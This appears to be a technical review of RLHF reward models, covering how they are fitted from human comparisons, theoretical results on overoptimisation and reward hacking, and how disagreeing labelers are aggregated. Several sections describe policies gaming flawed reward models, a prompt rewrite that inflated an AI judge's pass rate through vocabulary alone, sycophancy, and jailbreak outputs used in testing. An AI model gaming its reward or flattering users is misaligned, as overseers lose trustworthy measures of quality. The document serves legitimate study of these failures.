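# Reward models as stand-ins for human judgement: exploitation, labeler disagreement and labeler inconsistency

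## How a reward model is built from human comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's answers, giving each a single number that estimates how much people would like it. Developers train it on choices that people have made between pairs of answers. The reward model then takes the place of those people, scoring large numbers of new answers that nobody has read. Developers use these scores to train a second network, the language model that will talk to users. Researchers call this second network the policy, and the procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

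Reward models are used because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. A program can check a sum, but not whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone or an explanation suits the person who asked for it. People can judge such things, and according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a core intuition behind the method is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But people are slow and expensive, and training a policy requires scoring a very large number of answers, so a reward model does the scoring in place of people.

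### From a choice to a score

A labeler is a person who compares or rates AI answers for training data, usually as paid work. For each comparison, the labeler sees a prompt (a user's question or instruction) with two answers and picks the better one. In an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, reproduced in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the labeler holds a conversation with the model and then picks between two answers, with space for notes and an overall rating. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one. Most developers then discard the strength and keep only the winner. According to Lambert, Meta used the strength of preference in training Llama 2 but stopped doing so for Llama 3 after the gains shrank.

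The record of each comparison contains only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. "Chosen" means only that one person liked that answer better. It may still be incorrect, and both answers may contain the same mistake.

The step from choices to scores rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and which suits the ranking of sports teams from their match results. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), then

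P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. Only the gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself. Labelers normally compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices don't show whether a poem that scores 7 is better than a piece of tax advice that scores 5.

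To build the network, developers usually take a language model that already follows instructions and attach a small layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into one number. They run both answers of a comparison through it and compute a loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the chosen answer already scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the network's parameters to widen the gap in favour of the labeler's choice. The strength of the push on the gap equals the probability that the network gave to the opposite choice, which is 27% in the first case and 73% in the second. Labels that contradict the current scores therefore push hardest, which helps when the network is wrong but can hurt when the labeler chose the wrong answer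 by mistake. According to Lambert, developers usually go through the comparisons only once, because with more passes the network starts to fit the particular pairs rather than the pattern behind them.

A reward model can be trained on a modest amount of data. The one for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the standard recipe in 2022, learned from about 33,000 prompts. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Because those pairs overlap heavily, OpenAI processed all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged them. Otherwise, the prompts with the most answers would have dominated the result.

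*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out the assumptions about labelers behind the formula. Every answer has one true, fixed value. Each labeler perceives that value with a personal bias added and picks the answer that seems better. If the differences in bias follow a logistic distribution, the Bradley–Terry formula results. On this reading, the 27% of labelers who go against a one-point gap are mistaken rather than expressing different needs. But the paper also notes that the same formula follows if the scores are fixed and the randomness is in the comparison itself. A split of 73 to 27 can therefore produce the same fitted scores whether labelers disagree with each other or each would waver if asked again.

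### Two ways to use the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become likelier. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT on about 31,000 prompts. With nothing to hold it back, the process would drive the policy towards whatever scores highest, including text unlike anything that a labeler ever compared. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model. The policy is to maximise

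average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model. Each answer the policy writes has one probability under the policy and another under a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, measured in nats. It is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient β sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each nat of divergence.

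This objective has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, set out before they turn to their main subject. In the ideal policy, the probability of an answer is proportional to

its probability under the starting model × exp(score / β)

If the starting model is equally likely to write two answers and their scores differ by one point, the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.1. The exponential effect is the same whether the answer deserved the extra point or the reward model gave it by mistake, so a light penalty can turn a small scoring error into the policy's standard behaviour.

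The other way of using the score needs no further training. In best-of-n, one draws n answers from the starting model, scores them all and keeps the highest. Beirami and colleagues cite several comparisons in which this simple procedure gained as much per nat as reinforcement learning, or more. For best-of-n moves away from the starting model too, though no parameter changes: the answers that it lets through follow a different distribution from the answers that the model writes. Their KL divergence from the starting model is at most

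log n − (n − 1)/n

That comes to about 0.6 nats for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so large increases in n add rather little distance.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression, which researchers had treated as exact for some years, is only an upper bound on the divergence. For example, if a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and 1 scores higher, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, because the selected answer can at most become 1 every time. The formula, however, grows without limit as n increases. It is close to the true divergence when each possible answer is so improbable that n draws rarely produce the same one twice, which is normally the case for long answers but not for yes-or-no answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same bound in a different way and extends it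 to other measures of distance. The formula puts best-of-n and reinforcement learning on a common scale, so researchers can ask at what distance overoptimisation begins, when the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

The two methods depend on the score in different ways. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. This is true for best-of-n, since doubling every score leaves the winner unchanged. Under a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between scores also matters, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

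### Three places where the stand-in can fail

A good answer earns a high score only if the labeler recognises it as good, the label records that judgement, and the reward model reproduces the label on answers it was never trained on.

Labelers may misjudge which answer is better. A labeler who does not know the correct dose of a drug may well prefer a confident answer that gives the wrong dose. Someone who enjoys being agreed with may prefer a flattering answer. Lambert lists sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) among the biases that come from people themselves and that often fall outside the criteria a developer would think to give labelers.

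The label may also fail to reflect the labeler's judgement. A labeler in a hurry may misread an answer, or may find the two equally good but have no way to record a tie. Lambert shows a pair of answers that ChatGPT once presented to him, so similar in content that a choice between them carries very little information. If the developer discards the strength of each preference, such a choice counts as much in training as an emphatic one.

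The reward model may also fail to match the label. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. When they counted, the site had 1.7 million votes on 130 chatbots, and each chatbot had been in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. Reward modelling compares single answers, and a given answer is typically compared with one other answer, once. The network has to infer everything else from features of the text, so it can learn to reward a feature in its own right, such as length, that merely tends to accompany good answers.

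These failures need different fixes. More comparisons and a better network help the reward model's scores match the labels, while clearer instructions and repeated labelling help the labels match the judgement they are meant to record. Neither approach does much about a blind spot that the labelers share, and even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would reproduce it.

Nobody can observe a judgement directly, so researchers compare labels with other labels. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of comparisons on which two labelers choose the same answer. Its counterpart for a single person is self-consistency, the share on which one labeler makes the same choice when asked again. Percent agreement flatters, because two people who tossed coins would match half the time. Cohen's kappa, after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

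kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labelers agree on 73% of two-way choices, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time. They would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.23 divided by 0.50, or 0.46. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa also depends on how often each labeler picks the left-hand answer. If both picked it 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of comparisons by chance, and the same 73% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.16.

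This 73% is different from the 73% that corresponds to a one-point gap in score. If every labeler has a 73% chance of choosing answer A, and they choose independently, any two of them will agree on only 61% of such comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts middling agreement on answers of similar quality, so a low agreement rate does not prove that the labelers were careless.

### From Atari games to current practice

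The method predates ChatGPT. In Lambert's history, Christiano and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of a program playing Atari video games, trained a network to predict which clip they would prefer, and trained the program on the network's predictions. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to language models, using a reward model and a KL penalty in nearly their present form. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) applied it to summarization. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) then produced InstructGPT in three steps: they trained a model to imitate good answers, trained a reward model on comparisons, and used reinforcement learning against that reward model. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said it had used the same method with slight differences in data collection.

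In 2026 the learned reward model is one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two others, automatic checks and rubrics. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer against a known solution, and the result determines the reward. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly write a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge (a language model instructed to grade) applies one by one. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), reward models trained on preferences apply almost anywhere but need preference data and can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that a program can check.

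Published recipes mix these sources. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report of an open model, treats human preference as one of seven domains for specialised reinforcement learning, alongside mathematics, code and tool use. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) document Amazon's recipe, which has eight stages and puts RLHF last. They ordered the stages largely by how easily a policy could game the reward. Checks on mathematics and code come first, and a rubric judge for instruction-following runs early because they saw no serious gaming there. They consider the risk real for the preference reward, so they keep the policy's exposure to it short. That last stage raised the model's win rate on a set of creative-writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%, and on hard prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%. Both results come from a benchmark that uses an AI judge, so they are not direct evidence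 of what people would prefer.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a newer type of reward model, which writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring and ranking them. The developers also adjust the reward for length and add a bonus for concise, high-quality answers, presumably because they do not trust the scores alone to keep answers short.

The human choices in that recipe come from two public sources, NVIDIA's own HelpSteer3 collection and a subset of the votes from Chatbot Arena. Few others exist. Lambert reports that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, and he names the HelpSteer collections as the largest recent releases. Cost is part of the reason. He says a smaller contract with a data supplier costs about $500,000, with deliveries over some six weeks, and the standard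 terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data. The proportion of human to AI-generated preferences behind the latest models is also unknown. Outsiders can therefore measure how far labelers agree in a handful of public collections, but not in the data behind the chatbots that most people use.

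## Theory: what happens when an imperfect score is maximised

Suppose every answer has one true quality, and a reward model measures it with some error. Researchers call the model's score the proxy reward because it stands in for true quality, which nobody can observe directly. Several mathematical results describe what happens to true quality when developers train a policy to raise the proxy reward.

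### Three answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt. It writes the first and second 49% of the time each, and the third 2% of the time. Their true qualities, meaning the chance that each answer is acceptable, are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest score.

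These scores are 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, perhaps a reassuring tone, that happened to earn reward in the preference data. The feature's value is 0.2 in the first answer, 0.3 in the second and 1.0 in the third, which puts the third answer's score 0.02 above the first's.

The flaw barely shows in the model's ordinary output, where score and quality have a correlation of 0.88. If a tester drew pairs of different answers from the model, the better one would have the higher score 92% of the time, because the third answer would rarely come up.

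When a developer trains a policy against this score with a KL penalty, the ideal policy again weights each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β), so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

| β | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average score | Average quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
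| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.9 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 | 2.3 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 3.9 |

Quality rises at first, from 0.74 to 0.86, and then falls well below where it started. The score rises throughout, and quality falls by more than half over the score's last 0.03 points. Quality rises before it falls because the gaps between the answers' scores differ in size. The first answer outscores the second by 0.14, which is enough to matter even under weak optimisation, so the policy begins by replacing the second answer with the first, which is the best. The third answer outscores the first by only 0.02. That gap multiplies the third answer's odds against the first by 1.5 at β = 0.05, which has little effect because the third answer is so rare, but by 55 at β = 0.005.

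A correlation weights each answer by how often the model writes it, so an error on a rare answer barely affects it. As the score is maximised, those weights matter less and less, until only the score determines which answer the model gives. Best-of-n has the same effect as n grows. The average quality is 0.84 with 4 draws, 0.76 with 16, and 0.47 with 100, because the third answer is then very likely to be among the candidates. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which strong optimisation pushes a policy towards kinds of output that were scarce in the evaluator's training data.

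Many writers treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), he observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her wording is too strong for Gans's example, where optimising the flawed score helped considerably before it hurt. A developer needs to know how far they can optimise a given flawed score before the results get worse.

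### How accurate a score must be to be safe

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines what it would take for a reward model's errors never to matter, however hard anyone optimises it. The paper calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy can do better than another on the proxy but worse on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

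Their example is a robot that cleans a house. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. This incomplete reward is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the latter. A reward can also safely ignore some differences in how much the rooms are worth. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, giving 1 point for each is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, this reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more than cleaning the kitchen but is worth only 2.5 to the owner.

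The safe cases disappear when the robot can act at random. For example, if the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic on a coin toss gets an average proxy reward of 0.5 and an average true reward of 1.5. A robot that cleans only the attic gets 1 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though its true reward is lower. Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies can give their actions any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies just as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same value, and so can't guide training. The result still holds if we consider only policies that already do well on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

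A language model is a policy of this kind, because it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Even a reward model that ranked all answers correctly could fail the test. Suppose it scored Gans's three answers 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. A policy that writes the first answer 30% of the time and the third 70% of the time has an average score and an average quality of 0.55. A policy that always writes the second answer has a lower score, 0.5, but a higher quality, 0.6. The score would be unhackable only if the gaps between its values were exactly proportional to the gaps in quality.

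But those scores would do little harm, because a policy that maximised them would write the best answer every time, and best-of-n could only improve on the starting model. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it misorders any pair of policies, even a pair that training would never move between. In their example, a dishwashing reward would undervalue solving climate change, but this matters little because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do that. Almost every reward model is hackable in this sense, so knowing that one is hackable is little help in predicting how it will behave.

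When there are only finitely many policies to choose from, every true reward has some imperfect proxy that is unhackable and still distinguishes between policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs one more condition, which excludes the case where the policies differ only in how far they trade one fixed pattern of behaviour for another. The same paper extends the impossibility result to agents that plan with a flawed model of their environment, and shows that for these agents even a finite set of policies offers no such guarantee.

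Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must prevent reward hacking by limiting the available policies or limiting optimisation. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove a related result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But however small the amount of information, some proxy still improves on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. They call this Goldilocks' law.

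### When a KL penalty is enough

The KL penalty is the standard way to limit optimisation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and finds that whether the penalty works depends on how common extreme errors are.

In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the probability of exceeding some value falls at least exponentially as the value grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, it falls more slowly, so very large values are still rare but more likely.

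If the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, a policy can gain an unlimited amount of it while staying as close as one likes to the starting model. The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a very large value t, and raise the probability of answers with a reward above t to c/t, leaving everything else almost unchanged. Those answers contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the average reward. The cost in KL divergence is at most about

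(c/t) × log(1 / starting probability of exceeding t)

For a heavy-tailed distribution, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases. Suppose the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, and the aim is to raise the average score by 10 points. With t = 1,000, the policy must produce the extreme answers 1% of the time, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it must produce them only once in 100,000 answers, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If the chance of exceeding t were exp(−t), the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

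Such a policy behaves like the starting model almost all the time, but very occasionally writes something that the reward model vastly overrates. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting model can't be much better than it. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this outcome, because the developer sees a huge reward but gets roughly the model that training started from. Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but causes problems where real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

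If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the true quality of the ideal policy grow without bound. Kwa and colleagues found a similar division between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors when they replaced the KL penalty with a rule that keeps only answers scoring above a threshold. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares the error's tail with the goal's. Optimisation stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail, but it becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's.

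The errors must be independent of quality, and it isn't enough for them to average zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a normal distribution, and the reward model makes large errors on answers within one standard deviation of the average and none on the rest. The errors are unbiased and light-tailed, but the highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers that the reward model happened to overrate. The average quality of the selected answers therefore stays within that middle range, however high the threshold.

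To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the rewards two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The distributions looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for texts that would fool one of the models. A policy that produced the best text they found in 1% of its outputs would have diverged from the starting model by more than 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 points of reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts and measured rewards rather than errors, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

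Overoptimisation shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed it in simulations in 2023. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are not independent in practice. Gans's example shows how dependence between the two could cause harm without a heavy tail. All its scores lie between 0 and 1, and the harm comes from a large error on a bad answer.

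### How far a given number of comparisons can take a policy

The reward model's errors, treated as fixed so far, depend on how many comparisons it learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much improvement M comparisons can support.

Their setting is deliberately simple. There is a large stock of possible answers, and the true quality of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Any given answer suits a given prompt with probability p, so p measures the overlap between prompts, or how often a comparison made for one prompt bears on another. Someone picks M pairs without knowing the quality of the answers, and labelers compare them. The starting model is blind to quality, so its answers average μ. The trained policy may use the comparisons in any way at all, within a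 KL budget of K nats. Its gain over the starting model is then at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof derives one limit from the KL budget and another from the data. The first uses a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under the trained policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the starting model. Let f be t × (quality − μ), where t is any positive number. Under the starting model, quality is normally distributed, and the logarithm comes to at most t²σ²/2. So t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

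gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the limit becomes σ√(2K).

For the second limit, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The policy has no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected advantage of the best compared answer that suits the prompt, counted as zero if none is better than average. Call this advantage Z. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt. The exponential of t × Z can't exceed 1 plus the sum of the exponentials for all those answers, so its average is at most

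1 + 2pM × exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2)

Since t times the average of Z is at most the logarithm of the average of exp(tZ), the gain is at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and choosing the best t as before completes the proof.

Because the limit on the gain depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, extra data raises it very little. With σ = 1, p = 0.001 and a KL budget large enough not to limit the gain, the gain is at most 3.58 standard deviations with 300,000 comparisons and 3.77 with 600,000. Raising the limit to 4.58 would take about 18 million comparisons. The formula also suggests when to stop optimising. At 300,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 6.4, so a KL budget above 6.4 nats, roughly that of best-of-n with 1,600 draws, can't raise the limit further. Aouad and colleagues advise increasing the budget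 in step with log(pM).

Aouad and colleagues construct a policy that gets near this limit. They compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers to get a full ranking, and the policy then chooses the highest-ranked of a random few that suit the prompt. Its gain grows in the same way as the limit, with p√(2M) inside the logarithm and a smaller constant in front. Bradley–Terry noise in the labels changes only the constant. The guarantee requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, which means at least 8 million comparisons when p = 0.001. Nobody has shown that a policy can come close to the limit with the smaller datasets above.

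The theorem also doesn't imply that quality will fall. In the construction, the proxy scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons, so average proxy reward equals average true quality, and further optimisation does no harm on average. A decline like the one in Gans's example requires a reward model that gets these expected qualities wrong. Still, when Aouad and colleagues trained reward models in a simulation, the predicted square root of a logarithm fitted the peak gains well.

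### What the optimiser can reach

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved but not in which direction. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of raising a score: changing a model's parameters, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its prompt. A small KL divergence does limit how much the gap between average score and average quality can change. If the reward model's errors all lie within an interval of width 1, the change is at most √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, the gap can therefore widen by no more than 0.1. At 2 nats the bound is 1, which is already the largest change possible with errors in that range.

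Within such bounds, a policy closer to the starting policy can be worse than one farther away. In an example from Wahi, the starting policy is equally likely to produce each of three worthless outputs, and the reward model wrongly gives the second a score of 1. A policy that produces the first output 70% of the time is 0.28 nats from the starting policy, and its average undeserved score falls from 0.33 to 0.15. A policy that produces the second output 40% of the time is only 0.013 nats away, but its average undeserved score rises to 0.40.

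A larger example has five outputs and two faulty reward models. The starting model's average quality is 0.31. The first reward model overrates two rare, poor outputs. As the number of draws in best-of-n grows, average quality rises to 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10. Reweighting the outputs without restriction, which represents changing the model's parameters, produces a similar rise and fall. A third method, which represents prompting, can only shift probability along one fixed direction and by a limited amount. Its average quality ends at 0.60 because it can't concentrate probability on the worst output.

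The second reward model overrates the most common output, which is worthless. Best-of-n and reweighting now do harm from the start, and the restricted method does no better, ending with a quality of 0.04 and a score of 0.87. So a restricted method is safe only if the reward model's errors are on outputs the method can't reach. Wahi also reports that in a production system, a prompt change raised an AI judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

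### What the proofs assume

Most of these results concern what is possible or what an ideal optimiser would do. Skalse and colleagues prove that there are pairs of policies where switching from one to the other raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can earn a very high reward without a real gain in quality. Neither proof establishes whether training would find such policies. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase reward and KL divergence together. Wahi's reweighting is also an idealised formula, which doesn't model the path that real training takes.

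Aouad and colleagues assume in their theorem that the quality of each answer is independent, so comparing two letters of condolence gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise from features that answers share, which might take a policy beyond the theorem's limit, but is also how they come to overrate features such as a reassuring tone. The theorem also requires all the pairs to be chosen in advance. Developers can instead collect new comparisons on the trained policy's own answers, where a bad answer that was once rare would have become common enough for labelers to catch. Aouad and colleagues leave that case, and distributions other than the normal, to future work.

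None of the proofs can establish how large a real reward model's errors are or which answers they affect, and Gans's example depends on a margin of 0.02. The proofs also can't establish whether the labels measure the right thing. Aouad and colleagues allow for noisy labels, but they assume the noise is independent across labels and depends only on true quality, which excludes shared blind spots among labelers. If labelers want different things from an answer, there may be no single true quality for the score to approximate.

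## Theory: what one score can represent when labelers disagree

People can want different things from the same answer. For example, a student who needs financial aid wants to read about grants that a wealthier classmate would rather skip. The results so far don't account for this, because they depend on the assumption that each answer has one true quality for the reward model to measure. The reward model receives the prompt and the answers but not the identity of the person who chose between them, so it must give each answer a single score for everyone.

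### How the fit counts votes

Suppose every labeler is consistent, and 51% rank answer A over B over C while 49% rank B over C over A. A beats both B and C in head-to-head votes, 51% to 49%, but a Bradley–Terry reward model puts B first.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the general rule. If labelers compare all pairs of answers equally often and the data are unlimited, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is the sum of an answer's win rates against all the others. In the example, the counts are

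- A: 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02
- B: 0.49 + 1.00 = 1.49
- C: 0.49 + 0.00 = 0.49

The rule holds because each label raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's, most strongly when the label contradicts the network's prediction. These changes cancel out for an answer once its predicted win rates have the same total as its actual win rates. An answer with a higher score also has a higher predicted total, so the answer with the highest actual total must get the highest score. Here the best-fitting scores are 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C.

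| Comparison | Labelers' choices | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 33% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model is wrong about every pair but right about every answer's total. More labels of the same kind would not change this.

The winner also depends on which pairs the labelers compared. Without C, the reward model would put A first, since A beats B. With C included, A would come first only if labelers compared A with B more than 24.5 times as often as they compared either of them with C. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no set of scores fits all the win rates, training finds the closest fit, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. A developer therefore influences which answer wins by choosing which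 answers to show labelers, even if no labeler's preferences change.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that the resulting policy also follows the Borda count.

### Compromise, majority and strength of feeling

There is a good case for B, which is every labeler's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 49%. If satisfaction falls in equal steps, from 1 for a first choice to 0.5 for a second and 0 for a third, B averages 0.745 and A only 0.51. On that assumption, the reward model's choice of B is better than the majority's choice of A.

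But the steps between ranks may not be equal. Suppose the majority values A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, while the minority values B at 1, C at 0.95 and A at 0.9. The rankings, labels and fitted scores are the same as before, but A now gives an average satisfaction of 0.95 and B only 0.54. As Siththaranjan and colleagues show, the Borda count averages an answer's position in each labeler's ranking, so it ignores how strongly labelers prefer one answer to another.

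Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the possible harm with a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Say 80% of users lose 1 point of satisfaction when an answer mentions the grant, and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it raises average satisfaction by 1.2 points, but 80% of the labels favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to penalise answers that mention it. They add that catering to whoever feels most strongly could also be dangerous.

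The fitted scores rank answers by average satisfaction if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, with no gaps around zero. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because opinions vary far more about one kind of answer than about the other. In general, no method can recover this ranking from comparisons of this kind, however many there are.

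Such disagreement can arise even among people with the same values. In one half of a dataset from Anthropic, labelers were instructed to choose the more helpful answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs containing a safe answer and a harmful one produced by a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. A model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, and one trained on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time. A model trained on both sets did so 25% of the time.

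The Borda count also gives labelers a reason to lie. In the first example, the 51% who favour A could claim to rank B last. The counts would then be 1.02 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.98 for B, and A would win. It is hard to say how much this matters for paid labelers, who have little stake in the result, but users who vote on a public website may have a larger stake.

### How much average satisfaction can be lost

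*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much user satisfaction a method can lose, using a ratio from voting theory called distortion. Each user's satisfaction with each answer is a number between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the best average satisfaction that any policy could achieve divided by the average that the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is highest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 4 means that users could get only a quarter of the satisfaction that was available.

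In their model, a user shown the same two answers twice may choose differently each time. Each user's choices follow a separate Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference in score between two answers is β times the difference in the user's satisfaction. Here β measures how sharply people distinguish between answers and is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. At β = 4, a user whose satisfaction is 1 with one answer and 0 with the other chooses the first 98% of the time. If the difference is only 0.5, the user chooses the more satisfying answer 88% of the time.

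This wavering is useful because it reveals something about strength of feeling. In the example with equal steps, the majority would now choose A over B 88% of the time, while the minority, who care more about this pair, would choose B 98% of the time. B would beat A by 54% to 46%. If nobody ever wavered, the distortion of the Borda count would have no upper limit. With wavering, and no limit on how far the policy may move, it is at most

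((β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)))²

which is about 4.3 at β = 4. The expression inside the outer brackets is about 2.07. It compares the slope of the logistic curve at zero with its average slope between 0 and β, so it measures how quickly the curve flattens. The proof loses this factor twice.

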